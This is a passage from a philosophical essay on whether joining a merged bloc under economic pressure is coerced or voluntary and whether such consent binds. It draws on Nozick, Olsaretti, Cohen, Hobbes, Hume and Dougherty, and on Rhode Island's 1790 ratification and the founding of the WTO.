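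The answer also depends on which alternative we compare the offer with. Ben might still have close to $20,000 if the bank alone had stayed out of the bloc, but he would have $36,000 if nobody had merged. Zimmerman noticed the same thing about wages. In a competitive market, removing one employer's offer changes nothing for the worker, so an offer can count as coercive only if we compare it with a world in which no employer makes such offers. This comparison is less strained for a bloc than for capitalism, because we know what the valley was like before the merger.

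That knowledge also helps with an objection from Lawrence Alexander, which Anderson reports in an encyclopedia entry that shares Zimmerman's title, *Coercive Wage Offers*. Workers would prefer that their employers give them all their capital. If keeping one's own property counts as preventing this, practically every wage offer is coercive. A bloc could similarly give Ben its whole $100,000, and nobody thinks that the plain invitation is coercive because the bloc keeps its money. Ben's complaint in the closure case is narrower. He wants back what he had, which the bloc took a particular step to remove.

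### How much pressure

Joel Feinberg cared more about the pressure on the person than about its origin. In his example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for treatment that would save a child's life if the mother, who can't afford it, has sex with him. The millionaire didn't cause the illness or her poverty, and his offer gives her a new option. Feinberg still calls the offer coercive, because she has "no choice" except to comply or suffer something unacceptable, although he grants that it increases her freedom. He had earlier required a coercer to take control of the other person's options, but he seems to drop this requirement for the millionaire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

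On Feinberg's account, the side-effect invitation, the boycott and the closure are either all coercive or all not, since Ben faces the same two figures in each. The account captures how the decision feels to him, but it leaves out who put him in that position. It also makes very tempting offers coercive, as Anderson objects, and under it a person with an unusual fear can count as coerced by something trivial.

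Zimmerman holds that a proposal coerces someone into complying only if complying is considerably better for them than refusing. He doubts, for example, that a person who hands over $199 to stop someone throwing ink on a $200 blazer has been coerced. Measuring the pressure on Ben with his table of weights leads to the same strange result, with larger sums.

| Weight the bloc offers Ben | Orchard if he joins | Gain over refusing ($20,000) | Loss compared with $36,000 |
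|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $30,800 | $10,800 | $5,200 |
| 0.35 | $22,500 | $2,500 | $13,500 |
| just over 1/3 | just over $20,000 | almost nothing | almost $16,000 |

The less the bloc offers Ben, the less pressure it puts on him to accept and the more he loses. By this measure, a bloc that offered him just over a third would hardly be coercing him, since refusing would leave him only slightly worse off than accepting. The measure is useful for explaining why Ben accepts, but it misses most of the harm in the last row, which happens to him whether he accepts or refuses.

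### Threats with a sweetener

A proposal that would leave someone better off than before if they accept and worse off if they refuse is called a throffer by philosophers. Suppose the bloc announces the boycott but offers Ben a weight of 1/2. He gets $50,000 if he joins and $20,000 if he refuses, compared with $36,000 before.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anderson classes throffers as threats, because refusing would leave the recipient worse off than normal. In his entry on wage offers, he adds that how coercive a throffer is depends mainly on the strength of the threat, not the appeal of the offer. But under Nozick's condition about reasons, Ben wasn't coerced if he would have accepted the $50,000 without the threat and the boycott played no part in his decision.

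People differ in how much they mind giving up their own delegate. If Ben would pay up to $10,000 to keep his, joining is worth $40,000 to him, and he would accept a plain invitation. If he would pay $20,000, joining is worth only $30,000, so he would turn down the plain invitation but accept the throffer. If he would pay $35,000, he would refuse even with the boycott. The threat changes the decision of anyone who would pay between $14,000 and $30,000 to stay independent. Everyone who would pay less than $30,000 joins, and those who joined only because of the threat can't be identified from the membership list.

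### Four verdicts

| | Nozick | Wertheimer | Zimmerman | Feinberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain invitation | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Side-effect invitation | Warning, together with an offer | Not coercive, unless Ben has a right to the members' trade | Unclear: have the members prevented him from trading or stopped helping him? | Coercive if $20,000 is bad enough |
| Boycott | Threat, as long as trade with outsiders is still normal | Coercive if the boycott would wrong him and he can't reasonably refuse | Coercive if the gap between joining and refusing is large | Coercive if $20,000 is bad enough |
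| Closure | Offer, unless the closure wronged Ben | Coercive if the bloc still owes him his old position and he can't reasonably refuse | Coercive, perhaps only if the bloc meant to weaken him | Coercive if $20,000 is bad enough |

Some of the disagreement is about words. In the closure case, Anderson would say the coercion was whatever the bloc did to keep Ben from something better, and that the invitation that followed was an offer. Zimmerman would call the invitation itself coercive. They agree about what happened to Ben and who did it, so it matters little whether we call the invitation coercive.

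Wertheimer and Zimmerman disagree about whether we must settle questions of rights before calling something coercive, and the disagreement is about more than words. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot." Someone who builds wrongfulness into the definition of coercion has to deny that the officer coerces the gunman, while others can say that he does and is right to do so. Suppose a bloc of small growers boycotts Ben because he keeps selling to the supermarket they are trying to bargain with. Zimmerman could call the boycott coercive and leave open whether it was justified. On Wertheimer's test, we would first have to decide whether Ben had a right to be left alone.

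The four philosophers also pay little attention to where a proposer gets the power to carry out a threat. Anderson makes this criticism in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, complaining that Nozick's conditions on the coercer would fit a child with a water pistol as well as an armed robber. A robber gets the power to threaten by obtaining a gun and showing it, while a merged agent gets it from the merger. The nursery, the bank and each fruit buyer could do Ben only limited damage separately, because he could turn to someone else. Once one agent acts for all of them, it can make credible threats that none of them could have made before, even if nobody merged for that reason.

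### Rhode Island

The United States began with a similar choice. The thirteen states belonged to a confederation whose rules could change only if every state agreed. The Constitution, however, was to take effect once nine states had ratified it, among those nine. Rhode Island rejected it in a 1788 referendum by 2,714 votes to 238, a margin partly due to a boycott by many supporters, according to *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*. Only two of the state's thirty towns voted in favour.

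By September 1789, eleven other states had a new Congress under the Constitution, and Rhode Island's General Assembly wrote to assure them of its friendship and its wish to go on dealing with them. North Carolina joined that November, leaving Rhode Island as the only state that hadn't. Rhode Island held a convention in March 1790, but opponents of the Constitution had a sizeable majority, and the delegates went home without ratifying.

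In mid-May the Senate voted 13 to 8 for a bill to keep Rhode Island's goods out of the United States and authorise a demand for money from the state, according to Voteview's records. In the House, John Page of Virginia compared the bill to the Boston Port Act, the British law that had closed Boston's harbour before the Revolution. On 29 May, Rhode Island ratified by 34 votes to 32. When the news arrived, the House dropped the bill, according to the transcript in Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*.

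Rhode Island faced two of the four proposals in turn. First, the other states left the confederation, ending an arrangement in which Rhode Island had a veto, which resembles the closure. The trade bill then resembled the boycott. The United States traded with foreign countries that had no intention of joining it, so the bill would have treated Rhode Island worse than those countries, and the House lost interest in the bill as soon as the state joined. On Nozick's account, the bill looks like a threat.

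Wertheimer's test gives a less certain answer. A country may normally decide whose goods to let in, so Rhode Island may not have had a right to the trade, and some of the money may have been a fair share of common debts. The state may also have had a reasonable alternative, since 32 of the 66 delegates voted to refuse while the bill was pending.

We also can't tell how much the bill mattered. The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for states' rights, writes that many people credit the bill with finally pushing the state to ratify. But *Conceived in Liberty, Volume 5*, a libertarian history from the Mises Institute, describes other pressure. Providence, the main city, had announced that it would secede from Rhode Island until the state ratified, and Newport and other towns threatened to do the same. A single switched vote would have produced a tie, and any of these pressures could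 have switched one.

The case of Providence shows a weakness in treating a state as a person like Ben. The merchants of the bay towns wanted the Constitution and would have voted for it without any bill, so for them the Senate's proposal was at most a throffer with an idle threat. The pressure fell on the farming towns that had voted against the Constitution, and it came partly from their own neighbours.

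### Leaving the old treaty

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, from 1986 to 1994, the most powerful members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) removed the existing arrangement without boycotting anyone. Under GATT, which dated from 1947, countries had promised to treat one another's goods equally. In earlier rounds, they could often decline to sign a new agreement and keep their existing rights. This time the negotiators combined everything into one package, which lawyers call a single undertaking, and a country had to accept all of it, including rules on patents and services that many developing countries disliked.

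The package created the World Trade Organization and included the old GATT under a new name, so the United States and the European Community could join the new organisation and withdraw from the old treaty. A country that declined to join would still have belonged to the GATT of 1947, but the two largest markets in the world would no longer have had any obligations to it under that treaty.

*In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) argues that although every country formally agreed in these trade talks, the consensus hid a good deal of power. Its author, Richard Steinberg, found that countries bargained by legal rules when opening trade rounds and by power when closing them. In power-based bargaining, powerful states invisibly weight the process in their favor, and the result may leave some countries worse off than before, even though each could in theory have blocked it. His claim that this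 may happen is weaker than showing that a particular country lost.

The two great powers had a legal right to leave the GATT, so their conduct probably isn't coercive by Wertheimer's test. Zimmerman's answer is harder to predict. An editor once put two cases to him. In the first, a man steals the car you need to earn a living, then offers to return it if you do a disagreeable task. In the second, he makes the same offer after taking back a car that you stole from him years ago. Both times he removes you from a position you want to be in, but only in the second does he have a right to. Zimmerman admitted that he was unsure about the second case. A country that lost its GATT rights resembles you in that case, except that the country had acquired its position honestly.

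The answer is also mixed if we ask whether the powers would have left the treaty even if nobody else could join the new one. Leaving meant they no longer had to give trade benefits to countries that accepted none of the new rules, which helped them whether or not anyone else joined. But it also removed the only comfortable way for other countries to refuse the new treaty.

Goldstein and Sykes, of Stanford, argue that the single undertaking, consensus decision-making and an activist appeals body together made the WTO rigid and eroded American political support for it. They say the United States informally left the organisation under President Trump.

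### Going it alone

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". Some states have it when they can set up a new arrangement and gain from it without the rest. Doing so removes the old arrangement as an option for everyone. The remaining states can then only join the new arrangement or stay out, and they join if that is better for them. Gruber's main cases are the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Monetary System. He argued that some governments joined because staying out had become worse, not because they preferred the new system to the old one.

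Ben joins rationally and still ends up with less than he had before the merger. This can happen without anyone deceiving him, and even if the members don't care whether he joins. Many scholars of international cooperation had reasoned that states must gain from an institution if they join it freely, but his case is a counterexample.

Go-it-alone power is also more reliable than a boycott. A boycott hurts the people who carry it out, so Ben may suspect a bluff. States that benefit from leaving an old arrangement will leave whether or not anyone believes them. If a small group of poor countries had left the GATT in 1995, the others could have ignored their departure. The United States and the European Community could leave because most countries needed their markets more than the two needed any one of those countries.

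A bloc has this power only if it can gain without the people it leaves behind. Krier's developer can't, and neither can a bloc of two of Cournot's three firms.

If someone else's go-it-alone power leaves you worse off, that doesn't prove they wronged you. Under the confederation, Rhode Island, a small state, could use its veto to stop the other twelve from raising a common tax, and it did so in 1782. The twelve could reasonably say that they were leaving an arrangement that had been unfair to them. Likewise, if Ben had $36,000 only because the nursery was selling to him at a loss, he would be worse off when it stopped but wouldn't have much of a grievance. So Gruber's comparison with the past shows that a person has lost something, but it takes a further argument to show that they were entitled to keep it.

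The side-effect invitation is therefore the most awkward of the four. A bloc that can manage without Ben has little need to boycott him or shut his packing house. It can merge, deal mostly with its own members because that is more profitable, and tell him truthfully that he would do better inside. Nozick and Wertheimer would probably conclude that nobody had coerced him, but whether a person can agree involuntarily without being threatened is a separate question.

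## Can agreement be involuntary when nobody makes a threat?

Nozick returned to this subject in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a state that does little more than protect people's rights. He expected some readers to object that a worker doesn't accept a job voluntarily if every alternative is much worse. He replied that the choice is still voluntary if nature limits the alternatives, just as someone who would rather fly to town by flapping her arms can walk there voluntarily. If other people limit them, the choice is voluntary as long as those people had a right to act as they did.

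### The last couple to marry

Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry. The men all rank the women in the same order, from A down to Z, and the women all rank the men from A′ down to Z′. A and A′ marry each other. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but A and A′ are already married, so B and B′ marry each other. The rest pair off in the same way until only Z and Z′ remain. Each would have preferred any of the other 25 possible partners, but now they can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says that they marry voluntarily, because everyone ahead of them was exercising a right to choose a partner.

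He says the same of a worker who must work or starve. If everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights, the worker takes the job voluntarily, even though the others' choices together left the worker no better option.

The last person a bloc asks to merge is in a similar position. In case A of the 100-person example, once the other 99 have joined, she can refuse and get $10,400 a year or join and get $39,900. Each of the 99 only decided whom their own delegate would work for. If they were entitled to do that, Nozick would say she joins voluntarily. He would therefore reject the fourth premise of the argument against Ben's consent, that people don't agree voluntarily if they agree because refusing is unacceptable.

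But the marriage example is appealing partly because other people's weddings don't make single life any worse for Z, whereas each person who joins in case A takes $400 a year from everyone still outside. A closer comparison would be a town where landlords raise the rent for single people after every wedding. Z might then marry Z′ to afford housing. Nozick would still call this voluntary if landlords have the right to set their own rents, but fewer readers would agree with him.

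Nozick's test also depends on everyone earlier in the line having behaved properly. Suppose an organiser lied to get one of the first 99 people to join. The lie costs the last person $400 a year, so the test no longer guarantees that she joins voluntarily. But it would be odd if a lie told to a stranger determined whether she does, since she would have faced almost the same choice without it. If small wrongs don't count, we need to know how far a wrong must reduce her alternatives before it counts, and the test doesn't specify this.

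### Rightful force

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a counterexample to Nozick's view that people who act within their rights never force anyone to do anything. The state obviously forces a justly convicted criminal to stay in prison, even though it has the right to keep him there and he deserves his sentence.

The same problem arises if the bank joins the bloc and stops lending to Ben, leaving him with a $20,000 orchard, and he then joins to get a $30,800 one. Suppose that in one version his loan agreement had expired, and in another the bank broke it with a year left. On Nozick's test, Ben joins voluntarily only in the first version, although his options and reasons are the same in both. He might have to check the date on the contract to find out whether he had acted voluntarily. The date matters a great deal to whether he can sue the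 bank, but it is hard to see how it could affect whether he joined willingly.

A defender of Nozick could answer that we call a choice voluntary to say that nobody has wronged the chooser. But according to Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, libertarians treat voluntary agreement as necessary and sufficient for nearly every obligation that others may enforce. If "voluntary" only means that nobody violated Ben's rights, then his voluntary agreement can't be a further reason to hold him to the merger. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, similarly argued that libertarian defences of the market rely on definitions of freedom and voluntariness that already contain moral judgements.

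### Two cities

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that being free to do something else is not enough to make a choice voluntary. She compares two cities. In Desert City, a woman is free to leave and wants to, but she doesn't stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying in the surrounding desert. In Wired City, an electric fence stops another woman from leaving, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she could ask for and no wish to go.

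*Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Olsaretti's definition, on which a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. The definition doesn't require anyone to threaten her or violate her rights, so it supports the fourth premise. A person who is free to stay out of a bloc but can't live on what she would have left is in much the same position as the woman in Desert City.

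Under this definition, two people can also sign the same merger, one voluntarily and the other not. Suppose a decent life costs $30,000 a year, and Emil and Dana each expect everyone else in case A to join. Emil cares only about money. Dana would give up $15,000 a year to keep a delegate that works only for her, so joining is worth just $24,900 to her.

| If refusing paid | Emil (joining is worth $39,900) | Dana (joining is worth $24,900) |
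|---|---|---|
| $10,400, as it does now | joins | joins |
| $30,000, just enough for a decent life | joins | refuses |
| $50,000, as before the bloc | refuses | refuses |

Dana would have stayed out if refusing had been even barely acceptable, so she joined because she had no acceptable alternative. Emil would have joined anyway, so on this reading he joined voluntarily, although the bloc has made him $10,100 a year poorer.

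Emil might object that he joined to escape ruin, and Olsaretti's definition does concern a person's reasons. Bornschein explains this by asking what the person would have done with an acceptable alternative. Someone who would still keep her job works there voluntarily, even if she would starve without it. But this leaves open how good the imagined alternative should be. Emil joined voluntarily if it is $30,000, but not if it is the $50,000 he used to have. The lower figure fits the definition better because Emil can live decently on it. Using the higher one would bring back the dispute about baselines.

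This is a problem for the third premise, that many people will join because refusing is not an acceptable option. If everyone in case A were like Emil, all 100 could end up in a bloc that nobody wanted, and each would have joined voluntarily. Their complaint would be that the bloc had made them poorer, which can be serious even if they joined voluntarily.

### What people believe about refusing

Olsaretti later changed the definition to refer to the alternatives that the chooser *believes* she faces. A person can't make an alternative unacceptable just by thinking it is, but she can be wrong about the facts. Suppose a bloc advertises that outsiders will soon be destitute, when they would keep $40,000 a year. Dana believes the advertisement and joins for that reason. Under the revised definition, her choice is non-voluntary, even though she could have refused and lived well.

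The change also has the awkward result that a bloc could obtain more voluntary agreement by keeping people ignorant. If it hides how badly outsiders will do, people who think they could comfortably refuse may join for other reasons, and their choices count as voluntary. If it tells them the truth, some will join out of fear, and their choices won't count. Olsaretti could reply that agreement can be defective in more than one way, and that a person who doesn't know what she is choosing between may not have given proper consent either.

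### How good must the alternative be?

According to Bornschein, Olsaretti doesn't say exactly what makes an alternative unacceptable, but she thinks that going without food, water or shelter would. By that standard, nobody who could live on what they had outside a bloc would join it involuntarily. In a society where every figure was ten times as large, the last holdout would have $104,000 a year, so she could refuse, however much better off the members were.

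An objective standard also prevents people from claiming that they had no choice just because they hated falling behind. Someone with $80,000 a year whose neighbours in the bloc now have $200,000 may find the gap unbearable, but he can still feed and house himself. The gap can leave him in real need, though, if the bloc's members bid up the price of every house in town, because he may no longer be able to afford to live there.

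Joseph Raz sets a higher standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argues that people can direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of options. He describes a man trapped in a pit who has enough food but can only decide such things as whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. He also describes a woman on a small island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. Her decisions are all important, but she can never think about anything except staying alive. Neither has an adequate range of options, which Raz thinks must differ from one another and include both small everyday matters and choices that shape a life.

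On Raz's standard, even the holdout with $104,000 might lack an acceptable alternative. Suppose the bloc runs almost every workplace, college and theatre, and deals with outsiders only to sell them food and clothes. She lives comfortably but can't find an interesting job or anyone to start a business with. Another holdout might have only $30,000 but be able to choose among a dozen trades and keep most of her friends and customers. The standard suggests that this second holdout has more reason to consider refusal acceptable, though she earns less.

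Raz, however, was describing what people need over a lifetime, while Olsaretti was asking why someone made a particular choice. A woman can have a rich and varied life and still have only one surgeon who can save her. Using Raz's standard to judge single agreements would also make many ordinary ones involuntary, such as taking a job in a village with one employer. Using it this way makes the third premise easier to defend, because more people will lack an acceptable alternative, but it makes the fourth harder to defend, because people may want to count some of those agreements as voluntary.

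### When nobody does the forcing

Anthony de Jasay, a libertarian critic, objects in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that Olsaretti's account allows a person to be forced without anyone forcing them. He thinks she considers only the effect on the victim, and so treats a man who hands over his money at gunpoint the same way as a worker who takes a badly paid job to avoid unemployment.

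This describes her view accurately, but it is not obvious why that is a problem. We say that a storm forced a ship back to port without blaming anyone. De Jasay is right that the gunman's victim has someone to blame and that the worker may not. But we can decide whether Dana joined voluntarily without knowing who, if anyone, is to blame.

Ann Cudd argues that a social structure can coerce people even if nobody in it intends to, according to Anderson's encyclopedia entry on wage offers. An employer with many competitors can do little to limit a worker's options, but a system that lets a few people control land and materials may limit them a great deal. Similarly, no single person who joins the bloc in case A takes more than $400 a year from an outsider, but 99 of them together take $39,600. Cudd's view explains why the outsider might have a complaint against the whole arrangement even though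 she has little complaint against any one neighbour, but it doesn't settle whom she should ask for compensation.

Bornschein discusses a different difficulty, which Gordon Barnes raised. In his example, you are lost in a desert and meet someone who knows the way out and lets you follow her. You have no acceptable alternative, but she has done you no injustice. Olsaretti replied that an exchange may be unjust only if someone intentionally and avoidably contributes to making the choice forced. The guide would do so if she let you follow only after you signed a contract to work for her for ten years at subsistence wages. Bornschein doubts this, because the desert limits your options and the guide didn't put you there.

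That objection is weaker against a bloc. Its members helped put Ben in his position, perhaps without meaning to, because their merging cut his orchard from $36,000 to $20,000. The bloc also chooses what to offer him. If it offers a weight of 1/2, which gives him a $50,000 orchard, it resembles the guide who lets you follow. If it offers slightly more than 1/3, which leaves him barely better off than if he refused, it resembles the guide with the contract. If Ben needs at least $30,000 to live on, he might join involuntarily on either offer, but only the second looks unjust by Olsaretti's reply.

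People can also benefit from joining something involuntarily. Bornschein imagines a worker who has no acceptable alternative to his job. His colleagues form a union that wins better pay and safer conditions for everyone, and the new contract makes each worker join and pay dues. On Olsaretti's account, he hasn't taken on the dues voluntarily, although he may be much better off. Small growers who join a bloc that helps them stand up to the supermarkets could be in the same position. Bornschein uses the example against Olsaretti because he thinks applying her account to contracts would hurt the poor, who often have no acceptable alternative to the agreements they make. The example also shows that we can't tell whether someone joined a bloc involuntarily by checking whether it was good for them.

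### A room that only one person can leave

So far, the question has been what each person can do, given what the others have done. Cohen thought this could miss a kind of unfreedom that people share as a group. He imagined ten people in a room with one locked door and a single key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then shut for good behind that person. Nobody tries to leave, so each is free to go, but they are not free to go together. Cohen thought workers under capitalism were in this position because some could save enough to open a shop and stop working for wages, but the whole class could not.

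The bloc reverses this. Any one of the ten people in the room can leave, but they can't all leave. In case A, all 100 people can refuse together and keep $50,000 each, but anyone who refuses alone ends up with $10,400. Each can afford to refuse only if enough of the others do. Promises among the prisoners wouldn't get them all out, because the door is too narrow. The people in case A already have a good alternative, but they can't use it without some assurance that the others will refuse too.

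*Does collective unfreedom matter?* considers several ways to explain why Cohen's prisoners are less free than people who can all walk out one after another. One is that I am free to do something only if others can do it too without taking that freedom from me. This explains why the prisoners are less free, but it doesn't identify any problem with the bloc, because everyone in case A can refuse at the same time.

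The article prefers an explanation from republican theories of freedom, which hold that a person is unfree to the extent that others have power over them that they can't control. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind. In the room, anyone could lock in everyone else, so all ten are unfree even if nobody uses the key. A prisoner could protect himself by leaving first, but he would have to lock in the other nine.

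This applies to people facing a merger too. Someone in case A who worries that others will join can avoid being the last one outside by joining early, but that costs everyone still outside $400 a year. After the merger, one agent holds the uncontrolled power. Suppose all of Ben's trading partners join, but the merged agent keeps trading with him on the old terms, so he keeps his $36,000 orchard. Refusing is an acceptable option for him, nobody has threatened him, and he has lost no money. On the republican view he is still less free, because one agent could now cut off all his trade whenever that suited its members. Ben might join only to have some say in its decisions.

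Ben would be joining voluntarily on Olsaretti's account, which seems right if his alternative is a $36,000 orchard. The republican complaint is about his position whether or not he joins, and it can be remedied without dissolving the bloc. In the article's example, a person whose friend can visit whenever she likes isn't dominated, because he can shut the door, ask her to leave or call the police. If Ben had long contracts with the bloc and a court that would enforce them, he would depend much less on its goodwill.

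### Free and forced at once

David Singh Grewal's *Network Power* (2008) is about standards that let people deal with each other, such as languages and systems of measurement. As more people use a standard, it becomes more useful and its alternatives become less so. Grewal argues that people who adopt a dominant standard are free in one sense and forced in another. Nobody orders them to adopt it, and each has a good reason to. But as the network grows, that reason depends less on the standard's merits and more on how many others use it.

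English is his obvious example. A Danish engineer may have learned it because she loved English novels, or because the manuals and conferences in her field are in English, and an outsider can't tell which. Even if she is glad she learned it, people who grew up speaking English got the same advantage without any effort, and a language that nobody needs at work may slowly disappear.

Grewal's account fits a bloc well in one respect, because each new member pushes others towards joining even if the members don't want power over outsiders or know they have it. But the engineer can still speak Danish at home, while a person who merges no longer has her own delegate to use when she prefers. Grewal points out that a standard has less power over people who can use another alongside it, and a full merger rules that out.

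In case B, everyone ends up with $79,500, more than they had before the bloc, so it is fair to object that every useful network has this kind of power and that we don't usually regard the telephone as a threat to freedom. But in case A, the network's growth makes people poorer.

How the decision gets made may also be a problem, whatever its result. *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025) examines Waheed Hussain's claim that markets draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their judgement. In the version of case A in which people minded merging to different degrees, 80 of the 100 would have voted against having the bloc, but all 100 joined. Each of them judged whether to join, given what others were doing, but none had to judge whether there should be a bloc, and nobody else decided that for them. On this reading, Hussain's complaint would apply to Emil as well as to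 Dana, because it doesn't depend on how bad refusing is.

### Pressure by degrees

All of these accounts sort choices into two kinds, but the pressure on an outsider grows a little with each new member. Michael Munger, a self-described heretic among defenders of the market, calls truly voluntary exchanges "euvoluntary". He argues that circumstances can coerce people through unequal bargaining power. In Ben's case, the lowest weight worth accepting fell from 3/7 to 1/3 when his outside option fell from $36,000 to $20,000. As his alternative gets worse, he gradually has reason to accept worse terms, long before he is destitute.

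In *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski treats coercion as a matter of degree and rejects two simpler views. The legal theorist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state uses force to help owners keep others out. Zwolinski answers that, by the same reasoning, a person who won't donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it, since the state protects the refuser's body too. If coercion is everywhere, calling something coercive doesn't tell us what is wrong with it. The opposite view is that voluntary exchange is, by definition, never coercive. Zwolinski objects that it can't explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since on that view neither coerces anyone.

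He suggests accepting that markets, backed by state power, restrict people's options, and then asking how much this matters in each case. It matters a great deal in a company town or where workers have only one possible employer, and usually little in a competitive market with a decent safety net. The difference depends on how many alternatives people have, whether their vital interests are safe, and how widely power is spread.

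Zwolinski's view describes a growing bloc better than Nozick's test does. When five people in case A have joined, an outsider still gets $48,000 a year and can deal with 94 other independent people. When 99 have joined, she gets $10,400 a year and can deal with only one agent. Nozick's test gives the same answer at both points if everyone acted within their rights. On Zwolinski's view, the same kind of decision by a neighbour can be harmless when the bloc is small and part of something seriously coercive when it is large.

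If voluntariness comes in degrees, we can also admit that Emil was under pressure without denying that he made a choice. But that doesn't settle whether the bloc may spend his money. The merged agent either has his permission or it doesn't, so somebody has to decide how much pressure invalidates it.

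## Does agreement given under pressure still bind?

The last premise of the argument against Ben's consent is that involuntary agreement doesn't authorise the merger. "Authorise" can mean at least three things here. Ben's agreement might permit the bloc to merge his delegate and spend his $50,000, which would otherwise be theft. It might oblige him not to pull out next spring if he dislikes the results. And it might make the bloc's power over him legitimate, giving its agent the right, not just the ability, to decide things for him.

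Pressure can invalidate a promise without invalidating permission given at the same time. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, notes that permission releases somebody else from a duty, while a promise creates a new duty for the person who makes it. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, recounts a 1903 English case in which a ship in danger asked a tug for help. The tug's master demanded £1,000, take it or leave it. The ship's master agreed, but the court later ruled that he owed only £200. His agreement gave the tug permission to tow the ship, but it didn't oblige him to pay that price. Similarly, Ben could give the bloc permission to invest his money without having to accept a weight of 0.40 permanently.

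Legitimacy is harder to establish through signed agreements. Even if 99 people in case A had joined gladly, their consent would not give the bloc a right to rule the one person who refused, though the bloc would control all her trade.

The best argument that agreement given under pressure can still count as permission comes from Alan Wertheimer. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, quote his argument that we hope never to have cancer, but if we do, we want to be able to authorise surgery. A rule that cancelled consent whenever someone lacked an acceptable alternative would take this power from the people who most need it. Basu similarly argues that if courts refused to enforce contracts between rich and poor, the rich would stop dealing with the poor, who would then find it harder to get loans. So even if people without an acceptable alternative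 join a bloc involuntarily, as Olsaretti's definition implies, the bloc may still have their permission.

### A ransom and a ship

Thomas Hobbes thought that fear doesn't cancel obligations. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that in a place without government, someone who promises an enemy a ransom for his life has to pay it, because he gets his life and the enemy gets money. A weak prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear has to keep it too. Even in a country with laws, someone who promises money to a thief under threat owes it until the law releases him.

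Hobbes also relied on this view to explain why governments are legitimate. He thought people set up governments because they fear one another, and submit to conquerors because they fear the conqueror. He argued in chapter 20 that if fear cancelled agreements, nobody would owe obedience to any government.

On this view, Ben has to keep an agreement he made to escape a boycott, at least until a court releases him. Hobbes has a point, since the captive may die if nobody trusts his promise. But if ransom promises always bind, taking captives becomes more profitable. Enforcing agreements made under a boycott would also reward boycotts, whereas enforcing a patient's agreement to surgery doesn't give anybody a reason to cause cancer.

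David Hume's essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) attacks the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. Hume argues that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on daily wages can't freely choose to leave. He compares this to claiming that a man consents to the rule of a ship's master by staying on board, when he was carried on asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

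This applies to the variant of merging in which Ben's delegate rewrites itself, perhaps without his noticing. If he keeps using it because he would have only a $20,000 orchard without the bloc, his continued use is no better evidence of consent than the passenger's staying on the ship.

Hume's passenger never agreed to board, but in most of our cases Ben does. He is more like a man who boards because his island is flooding. He has given the ship's master permission to carry him, and he may owe a fare. It is much less clear that he has accepted the master's rule for life, especially if the ship never docks. If the master flooded the island to fill his cabins, the man probably doesn't owe even the fare.

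Hume thought people should obey governments because society couldn't survive otherwise. He argued that a promise to obey adds nothing, since our duty to keep promises rests on the same need. A bloc's organisers could use this defence only if people needed the bloc about as much as they need a government that keeps the peace. They would also have to justify the bloc by its results rather than by the signatures.

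### What makes a threat spoil consent

Dougherty compares two threats to a nightclub owner who is short of money. In one case, a customer says that unless the owner lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming and the club will lose $1,000. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours that will cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times for the same reason, to avoid losing $1,000. Yet the consent is valid only in the first case. Dougherty concludes that a lack of voluntariness can't explain why threats invalidate consent.

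He proposes that consent normally fails if a person gives it only because somebody has attached a penalty to refusing, and if she has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty changes her incentives. The owner has such a complaint about the rumours but not about losing a customer. Other complaints don't invalidate consent, so if the customer had once promised never to threaten to stay away, he would wrong the owner by breaking his word, but the consent would still be valid.

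If Dougherty is right, the fifth premise is false as it stands, because someone can agree involuntarily and still give valid consent. On that view, a person who joins a bloc to escape ruin gives valid consent unless she has a legitimate complaint about the ruin.

Dougherty's account also weakens the defence that "join or be left behind" is only a warning. He imagines a man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He tells her this out of concern for her, and she agrees. Dougherty thinks her consent is invalid, even though the man wasn't trying to manipulate her. So Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings may help decide whether the bloc coerces Ben, but not whether his consent is valid. The validity of his consent depends on whether he has a legitimate complaint about being left behind. Dougherty leaves open how his principle applies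 to pressure from social structures, though he suggests asking which parts of her surroundings a person has to accept.

Millum (2013) argues in *Consent Under Pressure* that a threat invalidates consent only if it is strong enough to control the victim's decision, a requirement Dougherty rejects. On Millum's view, someone who hands over his money to avoid mockery has given it away, because we can expect him to resist so weak a threat. The two accounts differ if the bloc threatens Ben with a boycott but offers him so little that joining is only slightly better than refusing. His consent would probably be valid on Millum's account, but on Dougherty's it is invalid if the boycott wrongs him, since he joined only because of the threat. Dougherty's answer is better here, because a bloc shouldn't be able to make consent valid by offering worse terms.

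### What the law lets people undo

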